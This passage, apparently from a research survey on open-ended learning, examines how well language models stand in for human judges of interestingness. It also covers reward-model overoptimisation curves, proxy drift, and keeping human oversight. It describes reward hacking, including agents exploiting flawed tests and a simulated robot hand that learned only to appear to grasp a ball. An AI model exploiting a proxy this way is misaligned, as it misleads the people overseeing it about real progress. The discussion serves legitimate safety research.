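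The researchers could read the written reasoning of six models. Between 96 and 100 per cent of these models' responses mentioned how challenging the game was, and between 48 and 86 per cent mentioned whether it was balanced. This fits the pattern in mathematics, although mentioning challenge doesn't necessarily mean equating it with fun.

Collins and colleagues also asked for predictions of who would win. GPT-5's predictions were closer to perfect play than o3's (R² of 0.82 against 0.71), but further from people's predictions. People's own predictions had an R² of 0.62 with perfect play, so beyond a certain point, a model that gets closer to perfect play moves further from people. This result concerns winning rather than fun, but it is a reason not to assume that newer, more capable models will agree with people better. The models in the mathematics study all date from 2025 or earlier, and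 a new comparison would be needed to show how well their successors agree with people.

Scientists' interest in research projects seems harder to predict than most people's interest in photographs. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024), 110 research group leaders rated 4,451 project ideas that a language model had written for them. They gave about a quarter of the ideas a 4 or 5 out of 5. GPT-4o then ranked 2,996 of the ideas by comparing them in pairs. Its ranking placed a highly rated idea above a lower-rated one 67.4 per cent of the time.

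A small neural network trained on the leaders' ratings scored 63.2 per cent, using only data on how the ideas' concepts are connected and cited in the scientific literature, without the text of the ideas themselves. It did slightly better than GPT-4o at the top of the ranking, where on average 49.2 per cent of its five highest-ranked ideas had earned a 4 or 5, compared with 45.8 per cent of GPT-4o's. Training on a couple of thousand human ratings can therefore work about as well as using a large model's general knowledge, at least for a taste this specialised. Only one person rated each idea, so there is no noise ceiling to show how much better either method could have done.

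*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports weaker agreement. Three models rated research ideas using the same instructions as the scientists, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 (an R² of about 0.12) on any quality.

### Judging what models have written

When a foundation model invents the tasks, as in OMNI-EPIC, the proxy observer has to judge another model's work. To test how people judge such work, Mishra and colleagues had three models write contest problems. They removed the invalid ones and showed 24 of the rest to 30 new participants, who didn't know where the problems came from. People found many of them engaging, and the average rating was about 60 for each model's problems.

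Models were poor at predicting which of these problems people would like. The best had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ratings (R² = 0.11), which could be chance with so few problems. The models that had agreed best with people on the original problems had no advantage here. The new set was harder to rank because every problem in it was meant to be interesting, and none was as dull as 28 + 13. But a proxy observer has the same difficulty when it judges tasks from a generator that has been told to propose interesting ones.

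A proxy observer may also favour machine-made work. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found stories by humans and by language models largely indistinguishable in quality, while a language model judging the same stories was strongly biased towards the machine-written ones. If the same bias applies to tasks, a screening model would accept too many of a generator's proposals.

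### Whose interest?

All these comparisons use a group of people as the standard, but the groups differ. The mathematics ratings come from people who already liked mathematics, and Mishra and colleagues note that beginners and experts might see the problems differently. The researchers couldn't compare the online participants with the Olympiad competitors problem by problem, because the two groups saw different problems and most of the Olympiad problems received only one or two ratings.

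Even within one group, the average rating can be a poor target. If half the players of a game rate a task at 20 and the other half at 80, a model that answers 50 predicts the average perfectly but matches no player's rating, and training an agent on that answer would serve neither half. Improving the model's R² doesn't remove the need to decide whether the agent should learn what most people like a little or what some people like a lot.

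Asking a model to answer for a particular group may not work either. Abdullahu and Grabner told GPT-4o that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and in one of two age ranges. It made the same choices for all eight combinations in the 116 pairs of pictures they could compare. They had dropped every pair in which the order of the pictures affected the answer, so the remaining pairs were probably those where GPT-4o's preference was strong and therefore least likely to change. Still, the test provides no evidence that a sentence in the prompt is enough to make the model represent different people.

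People's judgments also depend on context that may not affect a model's. Lyu and colleagues found that information about a product's market or reputation changed people's ratings of its creativity but had little effect on the models' ratings. For a household robot, this context might include who lives in the home and what they already own.

These studies all compared people and models on fixed problems, pictures and ideas, not on the behaviour of a learning agent. An agent in training changes its behaviour in response to the proxy observer's judgements, so agreement measured beforehand may not last.

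## How a proxy observer drifts from people, and how human feedback can correct it

A proxy observer that agrees with people before training can later drift, meaning that what it scores highly increasingly differs from what people would score highly. Optimisation can cause drift because selecting for high scores also selects for outputs that the proxy overrates. Age can cause it because people learn from what the system produces, while a proxy with fixed parameters does not. Feedback can also cause it when developers retrain the proxy on outputs it selected. Researchers have measured the effect of optimisation in detail and one part of the effect of age, but the feedback effect is supported mainly by argument.

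### How selection finds the errors

Suppose a generator proposes n tasks and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Each task has a true worth X to people, and its score is X plus an error Z. Let X and Z be independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that a task with score s then has an expected worth of

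$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the proxy's error varies as much as the tasks' true worth does, the highest-scoring task is worth, on average, half its score, but choosing among more candidates still finds better tasks.

Now suppose one task in a thousand is broken in a way the proxy can't detect, so it scores 10 but is worth −2. The table gives averages for the winning task with and without such broken tasks. Both variances are 1, and all these values are invented.

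| Candidates | Score, noise only | True worth, noise only | Score, some tasks broken | True worth, some tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −0.42 |

The winner's true worth keeps rising with noise alone, but when some tasks are broken it rises at first and then falls below zero, even as the score climbs faster than it does with noise alone. Testing the proxy before any selection would probably miss the problem, because a random sample of 200 tasks has about an 82 per cent chance of containing no broken ones. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* therefore argues that researchers should assess a reward on ordinary behaviour and again after a policy has optimised it.

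Gao and colleagues observed this kind of decline in their experiments, so simple noise can't fully explain it. They attribute it mainly to behaviour unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer ones higher even when the extra length doesn't help.

### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring the decline with real people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels and optimised against the proxies, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning. They could check the gold model's score for the answers at every stage.

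They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is 0 for an unchanged policy and grows as its behaviour moves away from the original. For the best of n answers, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

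where α and β are constants fitted to the data for each method. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more labels both led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A common safeguard, penalizing the policy for moving away from the original, only had an effect like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy.

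The decline occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgments. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse, so fixing one known way of exploiting the proxy may not be enough.

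Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. They prove that the average gain in true reward, Δ, satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the labels give no information about the rest. The system can therefore do no better than find the best labeled answer, and the best of N normally distributed values is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

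In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. If labels are the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent.

This is discouraging for open-ended learning, whose purpose is to keep moving away from the starting policy. The rule implies that K should grow no faster than log(pM), so each additional unit of divergence needs about 2.7 times as many labels. But the proof assumes that the researchers choose all pairs without knowing how good the answers are. It therefore doesn't cover feedback that people give during the search on whatever the system has just found.

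All of these curves describe language models answering prompts, with another model standing in for human judges, and an agent that explores a world may behave differently. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, whereas in NetHack only the agents skilled enough to hallucinate the Oracle could exploit the flawed test. Agents trained on false positives in visual scoring have learned the wrong behaviour, but the agents in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* kept improving on the true reward for as long as they trained, though training may have stopped before the true reward peaked.

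### A frozen observer falls behind

Hughes and colleagues argue that to produce artifacts an observer finds novel, a system must continually adapt to what it has already made and to the observer's changing beliefs. Their definition of open-endedness supports this, because if a system is open-ended for a person, a proxy that starts with the same knowledge and loss but stops learning must eventually predict new artifacts worse than the person does.

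Poor predictions can lead a proxy to misjudge novelty. When a robot first balances a block on a ball, a person and a proxy may both rate it as new. By the fiftieth variation, the person has understood the trick and lost interest, while the proxy may still rate each one as new. OMNI and Intelligent Go-Explore reduce this problem by listing earlier tasks or states in the prompt. This helps only to the extent that the list fits in the prompt and that a written list can convey what people learned by watching.

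The best measurement of ageing comes from Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*. A quality-diversity algorithm looks for many good solutions of different kinds. It sorts solutions into the cells of a grid and keeps the best one in each cell, so it needs a measure of how solutions differ, which an expert usually writes by hand. Ding and colleagues learn the measure from people's answers to a simple question: which of two solutions is more like a third? If the answer is that solution 1 resembles solution 2 more than solution 3, training reduces the loss

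$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\ m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\big),$$

where z is a solution's position in the learned space, D is the distance between two positions and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once solution 3 is farther from solution 1 than solution 2 is, by at least m.

In one task, the algorithm looked for good joint angles for every point a robot arm could reach. In another, it looked for policies that took a robot to different places in a maze. A program simulated the human answers by comparing true positions. The frozen version used all its labels on random solutions at the start. The updated version used the same number in four equal batches, at the start and after 10, 25 and 50 per cent of the search, on solutions found by then. The table gives average scores that combine quality with variety (higher is better).

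| Task and solutions counted | Frozen measure | Updated measure | True measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, all solutions found | 54.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Robot arm, solutions kept at the end | 31.8 | 56.4 | 74.8 |
| Maze, all solutions found | 35.6 | 42.0 | 42.7 |
| Maze, solutions kept at the end | 23.7 | 22.5 | 42.7 |

Updating the learned measure brought the search close to what it could achieve with the true measure. The results for the solutions kept at the end were much weaker, and in the maze the frozen version had a slight lead. The search found good solutions but then discarded many of them, because the learned measure put solutions that were really different into the same cell.

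This experiment measures only part of ageing. Only the set of examples behind the labels aged. The simulated person's idea of difference never changed, and the learned measure was a simple linear map instead of a foundation model. In the NetHack experiment by Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues in which preferences collected in advance failed, too, only the examples aged, because the language model that produced the preferences stayed the same. It is reasonable to infer from the definition that a foundation model's own judgments of novelty fall behind people's, but neither experiment tests this.

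### Retraining a proxy on its own choices

Retraining seems the obvious cure for age, but it can create a new problem if the training examples are the proxy's own selections. Suppose people like building tasks and puzzles equally, while the generator and the proxy both lean slightly towards building. Of the generator's proposals, 55 per cent are building tasks, and the proxy accepts 55 per cent of these but only 45 per cent of the puzzles. Building tasks then make up 60 per cent of the accepted tasks. If developers retrain both models to match the accepted tasks and repeat the process, the share rises to 69, 83 and then 96 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

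The system would seem to be improving, because the proxy would accept more than 90 per cent of proposals at the end, compared with about half at the start. Human choices can stop this process only if there are enough of them. If people's evenly split choices made up 60 per cent of the training examples in every round, the share of building tasks would fall to 54 per cent and then 53, but if they made up only a small fraction, the share would still rise.

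Hughes and colleagues mention a related worry, model collapse, in which models deteriorate as they train on model-generated data. They are more optimistic, and think a changing stream of data can lead to open-endedness if an external measure of validity guides it. The rules supply this measure in Go, but people have to supply it for interestingness.

The Game Boy experiment by Ashok and colleagues covers the first half of such a loop. A model judged its own attempts, and training on the ones it accepted made it play worse. But the researchers didn't use the retrained model as a judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's judgement narrowed. Motif, OMNI and OMNI-EPIC can't show this either, because none of them retrains its foundation model.

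### Open-endedness with human feedback

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to reveal flaws once a system optimises against it, for example when developers train a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting. As a remedy, they propose open-endedness with human feedback, which starts from a foundation model that has already learned something about human interest from text. People evaluate the model's judgements, and developers fine-tune it on these evaluations as often as necessary. This could correct mistakes, teach the model about unfamiliar skills and adapt it to a particular domain. Zhang and colleagues leave testing the method to future work.

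The proposal differs from calibrating a proxy once, as the SIMA Team did with human ratings, because the corrections continue as the system changes. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an idea of the possible benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a reward model trained on fresh feedback for each round, the predicted gold score is

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

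With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, a single round reaches its best score, about 3.1, near a distance of 10. Four rounds, each covering a distance of 2.5, would reach a total of 7.3. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it can't hold as the number of rounds grows without limit. Fresh feedback also doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from ordinary noise.

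The value of human checks depends on which tasks people inspect as well as how often they inspect them. In the example of the broken tasks, 63 per cent of the winners from 1,000 candidates are broken. A person who inspects ten winners will almost certainly find the fault, while one who inspects ten random tasks has a 1 per cent chance. But inspecting winners reveals only what the proxy overrates, so people also need to see some of the tasks it rejects to find what it underrates. Ding and colleagues draw their later questions from solutions that the algorithm has kept, so people may never see a kind of solution that the learned measure always rejects.

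### The cost of human labels

Ding and colleagues' simulated tasks needed only 1,000 labels for the robot arm and 200 for the maze, because the learned measure was so simple. The method also worked when some labels were wrong. When the researchers reversed 5 per cent of the robot arm's labels at random, the score hardly changed. With 20 per cent reversed, it fell from 72.5 to 62.6, still higher than the frozen version's score with perfect labels. People's errors may do more harm than random ones if many people make the same mistakes. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) also reports that learning a description of behaviour from human answers gave more varied solutions, by human standards, than learning from the data alone.

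For a third task, generating varied images from a text prompt, Ding and colleagues replaced people with DreamSim, a model of visual similarity trained on 20,000 sets of three images labelled by people. They used DreamSim both to predict 10,000 judgements and to measure how varied the results were, so that measurement is partly circular.

A study with real people gives better evidence. For each of 100 prompts, 50 people compared the method's images with random images chosen for how well they matched the prompt. They found the method's images more varied in 67 per cent of comparisons and the other set more varied in 25 per cent. They preferred the method's images in 58 per cent and the other set in 32 per cent. This shows that a learned measure of difference can produce variety that people notice and often like. The study didn't test whether updating the measure helps, because it included no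 version with a frozen measure.

Two prompts show the limits of the approach. For pictures of a city centre, the method produced little visible variety, probably because DreamSim did not generalise well to such scenes. For an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most people found the method's images more varied, but more than half preferred the less varied set. Because people don't always prefer the images they find more varied, a full model of interestingness would need to account for worth as well as similarity.

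People alone could not label observations fast enough for a typical training run. ONI's language model labelled about 810,000 messages in less than a day. The same number of human answers would cost about 8,100 dollars at the one cent per evaluation that Ding and colleagues paid, and would take 2,250 hours at ten seconds each. People can therefore check only a small sample, and a model has to extend their judgements to the rest. DreamSim shows that this can work, but a model that predicts human answers is another proxy, which a system can also overoptimise and which can become outdated.

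### Keeping people able to judge

Hughes and colleagues argue that, for safety, human observers must keep priority over artificial ones. If an artificial observer decided whether a system should continue, the system could keep producing powerful and possibly dangerous things that nobody could oversee. The system would also be hard to redirect, because open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to change and their products are unpredictable by design.

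Human feedback doesn't solve this problem if people no longer understand what they are judging, because their labels will reflect appearances. More labels of the same kind would only train the proxy to reproduce the same mistake more precisely. Gao and colleagues cite an early case in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp a ball, and it learned only to appear to grasp it. Their own experiments leave out this kind of error because the gold model's labels are correct by definition.

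Hughes and colleagues suggest several ways to keep people informed. Researchers could interpret the policies the system produces, though with current methods this would take formidable effort in every new domain. Automated interpretability, which uses AI systems to help explain other AI systems, might eventually keep pace with the system. Developers could also favour systems that explain their findings or aim to teach their observers. Since nobody can inspect every artifact, a system should alert people to those that are unexpected and possibly important.

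A system that waits for people to understand each discovery would be slower. But Hughes and colleagues ask only for partial understanding, which helps answer the possible objection that such a system would never get far beyond what people already know. Expert Go players, for example, can't match AlphaGo, but they have improved their results against it by studying its play.

They also note that experimenters can measure open-endedness for people by how well people predict a system. Developers could use this to check human feedback by showing people a series of the system's products and asking them to predict features of the next one. If further study stopped improving the predictions, the system would no longer be learnable for those people, and their labels would deserve less trust.

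### A fixed loss and a changing proxy

Hughes and colleagues require an observer to fix its loss in advance, but they expect its statistical model to keep learning. Developers can therefore keep correcting a proxy observer as long as they don't change its loss. For example, they can tell it which tasks the agent has already mastered, which only gives it new information.

Fine-tuning on human evaluations can't cleanly separate a foundation model's knowledge from its preferences, because its parameters hold both. But changing the proxy's preferences doesn't necessarily break the rule, which applies to the observer outside the system. If a person cares about useful tools and the proxy has been rewarding decorative ones, correcting the proxy brings it closer to the person's loss without changing that loss.

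The conflict matters when the updated proxy is also used to judge whether the system is still open-ended. Each update could then redefine what counts as interesting to suit whatever the system has just produced, and progress would appear endless because the standard kept moving. Judging by people's current opinions doesn't entirely avoid this, since people's tastes can also change as they watch. The definition allows for someone growing bored with bridges because they have learned to predict them, but someone who stops caring about usefulness after months of watching decorative towers has changed their loss.

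Developers can guard against this by updating the proxy that guides the search but evaluating the results against a standard chosen beforehand. In their simulated tasks, Ding and colleagues changed the learned measure four times during the search but scored every solution in a separate, fixed grid based on true positions. For interestingness, developers could choose the questions and judges before training, then have the judges rate samples from every stage without knowing which stage each one came from.
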